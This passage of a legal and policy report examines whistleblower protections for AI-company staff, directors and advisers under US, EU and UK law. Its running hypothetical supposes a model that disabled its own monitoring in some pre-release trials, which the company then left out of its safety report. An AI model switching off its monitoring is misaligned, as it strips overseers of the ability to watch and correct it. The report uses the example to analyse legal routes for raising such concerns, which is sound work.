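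If the protections are not in the final text, Grassley and Coons will almost certainly have to start again in January, when the current Congress ends and its unfinished bills lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That will not necessarily hurt a bill with three sponsors from each party, but Grassley will lose the influence of a committee chairman.

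### Rival federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues welcome them but consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals. Putting the protections in a large AI bill could help them pass alongside more popular measures, but they could also fail if the parties can't agree on something else in the bill.

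Anthropic's July 2025 outline of a federal transparency law proposed a different approach. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and lying about compliance with them would be illegal. Anthropic argued that existing whistleblower protections would then apply, because an employee who exposed the lie would be reporting a violation of law. This would work well for employees in California, where section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal law. Elsewhere, protection would depend on state law, because no general federal law protects private-sector employees who report such a lie. The proposal would also do little for an engineer who reports risks at a company that honestly follows a weak framework.

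Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect whistleblowers by overriding state law. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting it in November to override only state AI laws less strict than its own rules. New York's section 740 should be fairly safe from any such bill because it is a general employment law. SB 53's ban on retaliation would be easier to override because it applies only to AI developers, so its supporters will want Congress to exempt it by name.

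### Money, visas and the press

In their guide, Ganz and Koch make recommendations in seven areas, from who should be protected to what powers the agency that receives a report should have. The laws follow these recommendations most closely on the burden of proof, where SB 53 and the federal bill both use the two-step test that the guide recommends. The laws are weaker at addressing the practical reasons why an AI engineer might stay quiet.

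Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 mentions equity, which can be a large part of an AI engineer's pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose half of an engineer's pay is equity and she spends a year out of work after unlawful retaliation. Under the federal bill, double back pay would come to about $1.1 million if the equity counted, and about $557,000 if only her salary did. The guide argues that courts would probably include lost equity, but it recommends that the law say so, so that engineers can be sure of this when deciding whether to speak.

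An engineer who loses the job that supports her H-1B visa normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Grassley's federal bill would let the Department of Labor take 180 days before she could go to court. The aviation procedure allows the department to order her temporary reinstatement, which could help if it acted quickly. Ganz and Koch recommend letting workers on visas stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their reports. Only Congress can allow this, because states cannot grant immigration status, and Grassley's bill does not include it.

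An employer might also argue that a safety researcher who wrote up a dangerous result was only doing assigned work, not blowing the whistle, because reporting problems is the researcher's job. The guide recommends that lawmakers rule out this argument, and Section 1102.5 expressly does. The argument should also fail under SB 53, which protects people precisely because they work on safety, but the federal bill leaves more room for it.

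Fines are too small to deter a large AI company. California's maximum penalty under section 1102.5 is $10,000, which is 0.0002% of $5 billion, an annual revenue the guide describes as common in the industry. Ganz and Koch would set fines as a share of revenue and prosecute managers who retaliate. Revenue-based fines seem easier to justify than prosecution, because a manager who feared prison might keep a dangerous employee on the safety team if that employee had once filed a complaint.

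These protections help only if the agency that receives a report can understand it. The guide recommends that such agencies have technical experts and publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. An attorney general's office may have excellent fraud investigators but nobody who can tell whether a model is deceptive or a test is broken. SB 53's ban on retaliation and Grassley's bill give whistleblowers rights, but neither funds that expertise.

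The guide is more cautious about public disclosure than the "Right to Warn" signatories, who wanted to let staff go public when other processes had failed. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure of grave danger, but they don't recommend it for the United States because it would be "unprecedented" there. It is less novel than they suggest, because the federal Whistleblower Protection Act already protects some government employees who talk to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was about to cut security on overnight flights. Congress would need to extend this protection to employees of private companies, which would resist because of their trade secrets. For now, an AI engineer who tells a reporter about a danger that breaks no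 law has no protection under SB 53, and she would have none under Grassley's bill.

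## What protection do European Union and United Kingdom law give?

European Union law protects some people who take a concern to the press, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would do. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law, so an engineer in Paris would bring her case under French law. Every member state had passed a law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI workers, written for the Future of Life Institute. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, had reported in 2024 that several states still needed to improve the range of subjects their laws covered and their protection against retaliation.

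The United Kingdom has left the EU and relies on its own older law, which protects whistleblowers less than the Directive in some ways and more in others.

### How the Whistleblower Directive works

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and non-executive directors. It also protects relatives and colleagues whom the employer might punish. An outside tester, whom SB 53 does not cover, would qualify if she reported a breach.

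The Directive covers only breaches in certain areas of EU law, such as product safety, consumer protection and data privacy. A company can also commit a breach by obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. But the Directive doesn't cover a danger that no rule addresses, which is also the main weakness of California's section 1102.5. Member states may go further, and French law also protects people who report, in good faith, a threat or harm to the general interest.

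To be protected under the Directive, a whistleblower needs "reasonable grounds to believe that the information on breaches reported was true". If the engineer's six monitoring failures turned out to come from faulty test software, she would keep her protection as long as her belief had been reasonable when she reported them. Anyone who knowingly reports false information can face penalties. Motive isn't part of the test, so a company can't defeat a claim just by showing that the whistleblower disliked her boss.

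Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and tell the whistleblower within three months of the acknowledgment what they have done or plan to do. Member states must encourage people to use this channel first where it is safe and likely to work. But a whistleblower may go straight to a public authority, and New York's law often doesn't allow this. The authority has the same deadlines, though it can take six months to give feedback with good reason. Ganz and Koch recommend deadlines like these because they think the main deterrent to whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act.

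Article 15 protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, with or without telling the employer first, if "no appropriate action was taken in response to the report" within the time allowed. She can go public without first reporting to an authority if she reasonably believes the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it could do irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting would put her at risk of retaliation, or if there is a "low prospect of the breach being effectively addressed", perhaps because officials are colluding with the company.

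Koivula and Koch describe the first of these routes as open to someone who has reported "internally or externally", which is looser than the Directive's text. Under the Directive, an engineer who told only her manager, waited three months and then called a newspaper would not qualify unless an exception applied. Three months is also a long time when a company is about to release a model, so a whistleblower who wanted to stop the release would probably have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. It is unclear how imminent a danger from an AI model has to be.

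The Directive probably doesn't protect someone who sends evidence privately to a safety organisation such as METR. METR is not a public authority, and a confidential email to it is not a public disclosure, which the Directive defines as making information available "in the public domain". An engineer could therefore have more protection for telling a newspaper than for telling METR, which is better able to check her result.

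If an employer punishes a whistleblower, she has to prove that she made a report and that she suffered harm. The harm is then presumed to be retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment.

The Directive also protects her from lawsuits over the disclosure. She does not "incur liability of any kind" if she reasonably believed that disclosing the information was "necessary for revealing a breach". So if 20 pages of test logs prove that a company lied, she should not send 2,000 pages of its research with them. The immunity covers trade secrets, and no contract can waive it, but it does not cover classified information or lawyers' confidential advice.

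The whistleblower is also not liable for obtaining the evidence, unless she did so through a "self-standing criminal offence". She could copy a file she was allowed to open, even if company policy forbade it, but she could still be prosecuted for breaking into a colleague's account. The US trade secret immunity is narrower because it does not stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

### How Article 87 brings in AI

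The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI products and for the general-purpose models behind many of them. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, has applied the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". An employee can now report, for example, that a developer has broken Article 55 by leaving one of the most capable general-purpose models with inadequate cybersecurity.

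Before August, the protection was uncertain. In November 2025 AIWI argued that the Directive already covered reports of AI Act breaches because the Act was a product safety law. But the Commission said that protection would not automatically extend to these reports until August, though some might qualify under existing rules on product safety or privacy. Someone whose employer punished her before August for a report may still need to rely on AIWI's argument.

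The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect six days before Article 87 did, appears not to have changed that article. Its recitals on stronger supervision deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and do not mention whistleblowers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August.

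The amendments affected what people can report, because they postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to 2027 or later. An employee can't easily report a breach of a duty that has not begun. The delay did not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the law protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. The engineer whose model switched off its own monitoring might therefore have no breach to report while the model is used only internally. She would have a better case if the company were about to release it in Europe without the required risk assessment, because the Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur".

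### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the first in the world devoted to AI. AIWI had advised on the channel's policies, so this description is not entirely independent.

The Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or to an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. These systems include chatbots built by the same company as their underlying model and AI inside very large platforms such as YouTube. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the possible users. Reports about most other AI systems should go to national authorities.

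A whistleblower can write to the AI Office anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. The AI Office can ask questions through a secure inbox, and she can reply without giving her name, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This matters for technical evidence, because an investigator who receives an unexplained test log may need to ask how the engineer ran the test. The details of a report can still identify its author, as with OpenAI's Integrity Line.

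The AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should then report back on its response within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI says that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before giving third parties any information that identifies her.

A whistleblower who chooses the wrong form could lose their anonymity. The AI Office runs two other complaint channels, one for the public and one for companies that build on another company's model, and both require the complainant's name. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps files from the second channel for ten years after it closes a case, and that the company complained about can get access to them.

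The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on its use. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics, where available, on reports to national authorities, but this duty doesn't cover reports made directly to the AI Office. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many serious warnings the channel receives each year.

### Can an engineer in California rely on European law?

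An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but she almost certainly can't rely on EU law if her American employer fires her for doing so. Selling a model in Europe makes the company answerable to the AI Office but doesn't change the law that governs its contracts with American staff. AIWI says a California employee would not get the EU's protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch read the Directive as covering people who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, and people elsewhere whose employment contracts fall under EU law, so an engineer who worked from California for a French subsidiary under a French contract might qualify. These are the views of groups that advise whistleblowers, and a court could disagree.

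American law gives little protection to someone who reports to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 doesn't list the office as a recipient, and the federal trade secret immunity probably doesn't cover disclosures to European officials. An engineer who sends the office secret test results under her own name could lose her job and be sued.

She could also report the same facts to the attorney general if they suggest a breach of SB 53. AIWI adds that the SEC's whistleblower programme might protect her if the company misled its shareholders, but she would have to report to the SEC separately. The AI Office's main benefits to her are confidentiality, expertise and its power to act against the company in Europe.

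### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in Great Britain through sections it added to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To qualify, a disclosure must contain information which, "in the reasonable belief of the worker making the disclosure", is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of these:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
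- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to any individual's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The UK's list is wider than the Directive's because it includes health and safety. An engineer can report that a model endangers people without identifying a law the company has broken. Danger to one person is enough, so she doesn't have to predict a catastrophe. The Act also covers breaches of foreign law, so a worker in London can report that her employer has violated the AI Act or SB 53.

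In UK law, the conditions for protection become stricter the further the information goes from the employer. A worker who tells her employer needs only to make a qualifying disclosure. If she tells a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the government has listed for particular subjects, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's remit. She doesn't have to tell her employer first.

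Telling the media is harder. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that going public was reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions:

1. She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
2. She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells the company or a prescribed person.
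3. No prescribed person covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer will conceal or destroy the evidence if she reports it internally.

If the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature", she doesn't need to meet any of the three conditions, but she still has to show that going public was reasonable. A tribunal decides this afterwards, based on factors such as whom she told, how serious the problem was and what her employer did about any earlier report. Telling a specialist journalist about a hidden test result would be easier to defend than posting the whole test file online.

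The same test applies to disclosures to a safety organisation such as METR, unless the employer's own procedure authorises staff to raise concerns with that organisation. The law then treats a disclosure to it as a disclosure to the employer. A company could therefore give its British staff a protected way to raise concerns with METR by naming METR in its whistleblowing policy.

The Act stops Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism from blocking a protected disclosure, but it doesn't protect criticism in general. A researcher who says that Google should not do military work is giving an opinion, and the ban might still forbid that unless she also discloses information that meets the Act's test for a protected disclosure.

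British law has no equivalent of the Directive's immunity for obtaining evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, then told the school what he had done. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not the warning, so the Act did not protect him.

### Can anyone in Britain receive a report about frontier AI?

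The UK's list of prescribed persons had no entry for frontier AI in 2025. The Information Commissioner covered data protection, Ofcom covered online safety, and the Competition and Markets Authority covered consumer law. A worker could report an AI problem to one of these bodies if the problem fell within its subject. The Health and Safety Executive's entry included dangers to the public from people's work. Read literally, that might cover training a dangerous model, but the agency inspects factories and building sites and seems poorly suited to handle a model's test log. Members of Parliament were also on the list, but only for subjects that another entry covered.

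The most notable omission from the list was the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. It probably has more of the necessary expertise than any regulator on the list. But a researcher who warned the institute would have to meet the same strict test as one who went to a newspaper, unless her employer's procedure authorised the disclosure. Ministers could add the institute to the list without an AI bill.

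The UK government promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models but had published no bill by the end of 2025. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds sexual harassment to the list of qualifying disclosures but contains no provisions specific to AI. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, has repeatedly introduced private member's bills to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower, which could set standards and help whistleblowers. Such bills seldom become law without government support.

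### One false safety report in London and Paris

Suppose a company sells a model in Britain and France, and claims in its published safety report that the model never interfered with its monitoring. Two of the company's researchers, one employed in London and one in Paris, have the same log showing that the model did so in 6 of 40 trials before release.

The Paris researcher has to connect the false report to a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so she could argue that the company hid a risk it should have dealt with. A false statement to the public does not automatically violate the Act, but her case would be stronger if the company had given the AI Office the same false account. If those arguments failed, she could turn to the wider French rule on threats to the general interest.

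The London researcher has more grounds to choose from. She could rely on the same breach of the AI Act, on a breach of SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or on the danger to people's health or safety. Any one of these would be enough, provided her belief was reasonable and she thought the disclosure was in the public interest.

| Whom she tells | Paris | London |
| --- | --- | --- |
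| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| The AI Office | Protected, even if she has not told her manager | Must meet the same test as for a newspaper, because it is not a prescribed person |
| A consumer regulator | Protected if the false report may break EU consumer law | Protected if the Competition and Markets Authority covers the matter and she believes the information is substantially true |
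| METR, in confidence | Probably not protected | Must meet the same test as for a newspaper, unless company procedure authorises it |
| A newspaper | Protected after an authority fails to act in time, or if an exception applies | Protected if she has told her employer and going public is reasonable, or if another route applies |

Suppose both researchers tell their managers on 1 September and hear nothing for a month. The London researcher could go to a newspaper on 1 October because she has already told her employer, but she would risk a tribunal later finding her decision unreasonable. The Paris researcher would first have to report to the AI Office or a national authority, unless the danger was imminent or another exception applied. If she reported on 1 October, she might have to wait until January, or April in a complicated case, before going public. However, she would have a clearer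 idea than the London researcher of when the law allowed her to speak.

If the company then dismissed both of them for "poor performance", the Paris researcher would be in a stronger position. Once she had proved that she made a protected report and lost her job, the company would have to justify the dismissal. In London, the tribunal would have to find that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, and if the researcher had less than two years' service, she would have to prove this herself. She could ask the tribunal to keep her salary going until the hearing, but she would have to apply within seven days of losing her job.

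The London researcher could at least argue that the disclosure was the real reason for the dismissal, even if the executive who signed it knew nothing about the log. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to an employee's disclosure by building a false case that she was bad at her job, and a second manager believed it and dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the real reason was the disclosure, even though the second manager didn't know that.

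## Can a board member lawfully take a concern outside the company?

The researchers in London and Paris were employees. A director, trustee or outside adviser who read the same log would have to ask both whether she may reveal it and whether the law protects her if the company retaliates. The answers can differ. For example, a director may be free to tell the SEC that her company lied to investors but have no legal claim if the company leaves her off the ballot at the next board election.

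### What binds a director

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. A director owes the company loyalty, which means acting in good faith for its benefit rather than her own. That duty includes confidentiality, so she normally may not share what she learns in the boardroom unless the board agrees, even if she has not signed a confidentiality agreement.

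Breaking this rule doesn't automatically cost a director her seat. In 2006 investigators working for Hewlett-Packard's chair found that George Keyworth, a long-serving director, had been talking to a reporter. The board asked him to resign. He refused, because in an ordinary Delaware company only the stockholders can remove a director, and he stayed for several more months. (The investigators had obtained phone records under false pretences, which did the company more harm than the leak.)

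Directors must also make sure serious problems reach them. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company's illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety, and its minutes showed no discussion of the contamination reports its managers had received. Gregory's *Board Oversight of AI Risk Through an Ethical Lens* advises boards to assign any "mission-critical" AI safety risk to a committee and to record it in the committee's charter, agenda and minutes.

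Stockholders rarely win these cases, because they have to prove bad faith and not just poor judgement. Delaware judges have also applied the duty mostly to illegal conduct. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of a lawsuit claiming that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, partly because banks normally take business risks. Directors who ignored a dangerous but lawful AI model might avoid liability for the same reason. SB 53 makes that harder at large developers, because a company that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks the law.

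The *Caremark* duty obliges a director to act on a warning, but it doesn't permit her to publish it. Delaware law entitles her to see company records for any purpose reasonably related to her position, and she can ask for an investigation and call a vote. If the other directors outvote her, she probably may go to a regulator, though whether she must is unclear. A company has no legitimate interest in concealing a crime, so a judge would be very unlikely to find her disloyal for reporting one in confidence. It would be much harder to defend telling a newspaper about a danger that breaks no law.

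Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. On safety questions, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires directors to consider only the company's mission. A director can therefore vote to delay a profitable model without breaching her duty to the stockholders. But these rules don't let her take a concern to anyone she couldn't already tell, and under the Delaware statute only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

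Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation do have an obvious official to approach, because state attorneys general supervise charities.

Legal privilege limits what all these people can disclose. It keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client out of court, and the client of a company's lawyer is the company. A director can usually read the advice but can't waive the privilege by herself. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that control of the privilege passes to a company's new managers, so a former director can't waive it either. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the general counsel that a model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 40 trials, privilege may protect the email, but it doesn't protect the fact that the model did this.

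### What binds trustees and outside advisers

A trustee's duties come mainly from the trust deed, the document that sets out the trust's purpose and powers. Anthropic's trustees serve the purpose of their trust, not the company's stockholders, so a trustee could argue that this purpose sometimes requires a public warning. That argument would fail if the deed forbade such a warning, or if the trustees had signed a confidentiality agreement to see company information and that agreement forbade it. A trustee who can't tell what the deed allows can ask a court for instructions, which is a normal procedure in trust law. The court may agree to keep sensitive papers secret, but the procedure is unlikely to be quick enough to stop a release.

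An outside adviser is usually bound only by her contract, and its confidentiality clause normally still applies after she leaves. An adviser who has not signed a confidentiality clause, like DeepMind Health's reviewers, is much freer to speak. English courts can still enforce a duty of confidence against her if she knew the information was secret, though she can argue that the public interest justified disclosing it.

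### Which whistleblower laws cover them?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who could lose a job. In the table, "director" means a non-executive director, and "staff member" means an employee who sits on an internal ethics committee.

| Law | Director | Trustee | Staff member | Outside adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the job covers the risk of critical safety incidents | Not if unpaid; arguable if paid |
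| New York section 740 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if working as an independent contractor |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if employed by a contractor; unclear if self-employed |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if the company counts as an employer | Same as for a director | Yes, after reporting to the SEC | Same as for a director |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Arguable if paid | Arguable if the company pays | Yes | Yes, if paid |
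| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, even if unpaid |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely, unless her contract makes her a "worker" |

A paid adviser in California has a stronger argument for protection under SB 53 than the law's wording suggests. SB 53 protects "employees", and California's Labor Code presumes that anyone paid for work is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing that kind of work. An AI developer could find it hard to show that assessing AI risks is outside its usual business. But the rule has many exceptions, and the argument is untested for ethics boards.

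Dodd-Frank lets any individual report to the SEC, but its ban on retaliation applies to employers, as the SEC noted when it adopted its whistleblower rules. A director who isn't an employee may therefore qualify as a whistleblower under the Act but have no employer to sue for retaliation.

The federal AI bill covers contractors, but the U.S. Senate text defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation" for work. A company that pays an adviser $500 a meeting should meet that definition, but one that only reimburses her train fare probably wouldn't. A director who receives fees could also claim to be a contractor, although the bill doesn't mention directors.

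Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2020), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reads that phrase in Sarbanes-Oxley as including directors and audit committees. If courts agreed, an engineer would be protected when reporting a concern to a director, but the director might have no protection for passing it on.

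Ganz and Koch want lawmakers to extend whistleblower protection to board members, and point out that some of the people best placed to notice a danger lack protection because they are volunteers. Europe has already done much of this. Article 4 of the Whistleblower Directive covers members of a company's "administrative, management or supervisory body", including non-executive members, as well as volunteers. Wrigleys, an English law firm, quotes that phrase in discussing unpaid trustees. Trustees of a separate body such as Anthropic's don't clearly fit it, but the article's list is only a minimum, and the article also covers others who learn of a breach through work. But most advisers to a company in San Francisco have too little connection to Europe to rely on the directive.

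### A British trustee's case

British law protects "workers", a category that includes people who contract to do work personally, unless they do it for a client or customer of their own business. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* says that volunteers, non-executive directors and most self-employed people are unlikely to qualify.

Nigel MacLennan tried to win whistleblower protection for trustees. He was an unpaid trustee and president-elect of the British Psychological Society, and says he made 13 protected disclosures in 2020. The society expelled him in May 2021 after allegations of bullying, which he denied. An employment tribunal dismissed his claim because he had no contract with the society, according to BCLP's *Can only workers be whistleblowers?* (2026). But the Supreme Court had already decided in *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019) that a judge without a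 contract could have whistleblower protection, because denying it would breach her human rights. MacLennan argued that trustees should have the same protection.

In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Nigel MacLennan v The British Psychological Society* (2024), Judge Tayler agreed with the employment tribunal that MacLennan had no contract, but sent the human rights question back to it. He thought the employment tribunal had given too much weight to the lack of pay and should also have considered a trustee's responsibilities and likelihood of discovering wrongdoing.

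MacLennan lost again in February 2026. Judge Butler held that trustees oversee a charity and are not subordinate to it, that they can take concerns to the Charity Commission, and that they have no livelihood to lose. He also accepted that a trustee who sues his own charity has a conflict of interest and could cost it a lot of money. Bates Wells' *Charity trustees as whistleblowers* notes that the ruling doesn't bind other tribunals and that MacLennan said he would appeal.

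These reasons apply only partly to an AI company. A trustee like Anthropic's also oversees the organisation from outside its hierarchy, but she is paid for her time. A whistleblowing claim wouldn't threaten the finances of a company worth over a trillion dollars. And Britain has no frontier AI regulator equivalent to the Charity Commission. In a British claim, such a trustee would have a stronger argument than MacLennan had, but she could still lose.

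Parliament may settle the question first. In October 2026 the government opened a consultation, running until 8 January 2027, on whether to protect non-executive directors, trustees, volunteers and more self-employed people. It proposes to consider how likely each group is to encounter wrongdoing, how much the public would gain if they spoke up, how vulnerable they are to retaliation, and whether they can report another way. It provisionally thinks that volunteers may not be suitable but that some self-employed people have a stronger case, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). A paid outside adviser could therefore gain protection that an unpaid adviser on the same council would not. The government is also asking whether to add AI risks, including risks to public safety and critical infrastructure, to the kinds of wrongdoing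 that workers can report, according to Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026).

### Can a director collect an SEC award?

The SEC's rules on whistleblower awards usually exclude a director, officer or trustee who heard about the misconduct from someone else or through the company's own system for handling violations. Otherwise, the people who are supposed to fix a problem could profit by letting it reach the SEC. An excluded director still has the right to report.

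The rule reproduced by eCFR has three exceptions. A director can qualify for an award if she reasonably believes that:

- telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or
- the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.

She can also qualify 120 days after giving the information to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or her supervisor. If they already knew, the 120 days start when she receives the information.

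Suppose a director tells the general counsel on 1 March that the company has lied to investors about a model's safety tests. Under the 120-day exception, she could report to the SEC and seek an award from 29 June. If she reported on 2 March, she would need another exception to qualify for an award, and a danger to the public would help her only if it also threatened investors' money. She therefore has a financial incentive to wait four months, during which the company could release the model. In 2015, the SEC used the 120-day exception to award between $475,000 and $575,000 to a former company officer.

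### An outside adviser takes a test result outside

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco pays an outside adviser $40,000 a year to sit on its ethics council. Her contract has a confidentiality clause, and either side can end it with 30 days' notice. On 1 May the company publishes a safety report for a new model, stating that its tests found no interference with monitoring. The adviser has seen a test, left out of the report, in which the model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 40 trials. The company plans to release the model on 1 June.

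On 4 May she emails the council's chair and the head of safety, identifies the test by its date, and asks why the report omits it. There may be a good answer, such as a later test that traced the failures to faulty software. Both recipients are entitled to know what she tells them, so she doesn't breach her contract. The company could still end that contract or stop showing her results, and she would then have to rely on the untested argument that she is legally an employee. Her best practical protection is the email, which proves what she asked and when.

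The head of safety replies that the result was "not representative". At the council's meeting on 13 May, the council member asks for the minutes to record her question, the answer and her disagreement, and asks the chair to send them to the directors. A 2025 change to Delaware law largely limits stockholders to inspecting formal documents, such as board minutes and papers given to the board, so they may never be able to inspect minutes that stay with an advisory council. Her request may annoy her colleagues, and if the chair softens the wording, she should send a written correction. She shouldn't take the test logs home, because doing so could breach her contract and give the company a reason to dismiss her.

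**Independent counsel.** The company's lawyers can't advise her, so she hires her own, paying perhaps $6,000 for ten hours. Federal trade secret immunity lets her tell this lawyer about the test in confidence because she suspects a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements. In theory the company could still sue her for breach of contract, so she describes the result but hands over no documents. Her conversations with the lawyer are privileged, and the privilege belongs to her rather than the company. Ideally, she would have seen the lawyer before sending the email.

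**The full board.** On 18 May she writes to every director, not just the chief executive, and asks for a reply within a week. Her lawyer first checks that her contract doesn't restrict her to a single contact at the company. Once she has warned the directors of a possible breach of law, any who knowingly ignore the warning risk a *Caremark* claim. Each director can also demand the test records, which the adviser has no right to do. The board can end her contract without giving a reason. If the federal AI bill were law, ending the contract because of her letter would probably be illegal.

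**A regulator.** A week passes without a reply, so she reports the omission to California's attorney general. The trade secret immunity covers this report too, if she makes it in confidence. If the company told investors what it told the public, she can also go to the SEC, even if her contract forbids it. Unlike a director, she would usually be eligible for an award. Both reports depend on her suspecting a breach of law. If the company had never claimed that its tests found no interference and had no duty to publish the result, her contract might forbid her to tell either agency. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements that conflict with the public interest, but she couldn't rely on that.

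The board member can resign at any time, but she would then lose access to the company's tests and still be bound by the confidentiality clause. If she stays until the attorney general's office has questioned her, she can at least say whether the company has corrected the report.

If a director of a listed company resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, SEC rules require the company to describe the disagreement publicly within four business days and to file any letter she wrote about it. Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in 2006 in protest at the company's investigation of boardroom leaks. Hewlett-Packard announced his departure without giving his reasons, and the SEC later found that it had broken this rule. A director's letter could therefore put a safety dispute on the public record, though she would still need a lawyer to check that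 it revealed no more than her duty of confidence allowed.

The adviser has the least protection if she makes a public statement. Unless she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can criticise the safety report using public information. If she publishes the figure of 6 in 40, the company can sue her for breach of contract, and no American whistleblower law clearly protects her. The company might struggle to prove a specific financial loss, but she could spend far more than her $40,000 fee defending herself. California lets people ask a court to dismiss lawsuits over public speech early, but a lawsuit based on a signed contract might well survive that request.

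She would be safer waiting to see what the attorney general does, even though the model might be released in the meantime. If the state sues and describes the six failures in its complaint, she can discuss the complaint's contents without revealing a secret.

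## What has happened to people who spoke out?

The adviser who considered publishing the figure of 6 in 40 is fictional, but real employees have faced similar choices. Some lost their jobs, some changed a product, and a few did both. AIWI has collected their stories in the most detailed study of AI whistleblowers so far.

### AIWI's study of 22 cases

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases in which insiders raised concerns about AI, and published 22 of them. Six are about people who gave their names, though one, Daniel Kokotajlo's, also lists six other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter. The other 16 are about insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists. Six of those insider cases were at OpenAI and five at xAI.

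In all six named cases, the whistleblower tried internal channels first and went outside later. AIWI also found company-level change in every case, but it uses that term for very different outcomes. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google dropped the project. When Shane Jones complained about Microsoft's image generator, the company updated some safety features and kept the product on the market.

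Three of the six whistleblowers founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they complained about. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla after he helped prevent an accident there, and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but is still unemployed.

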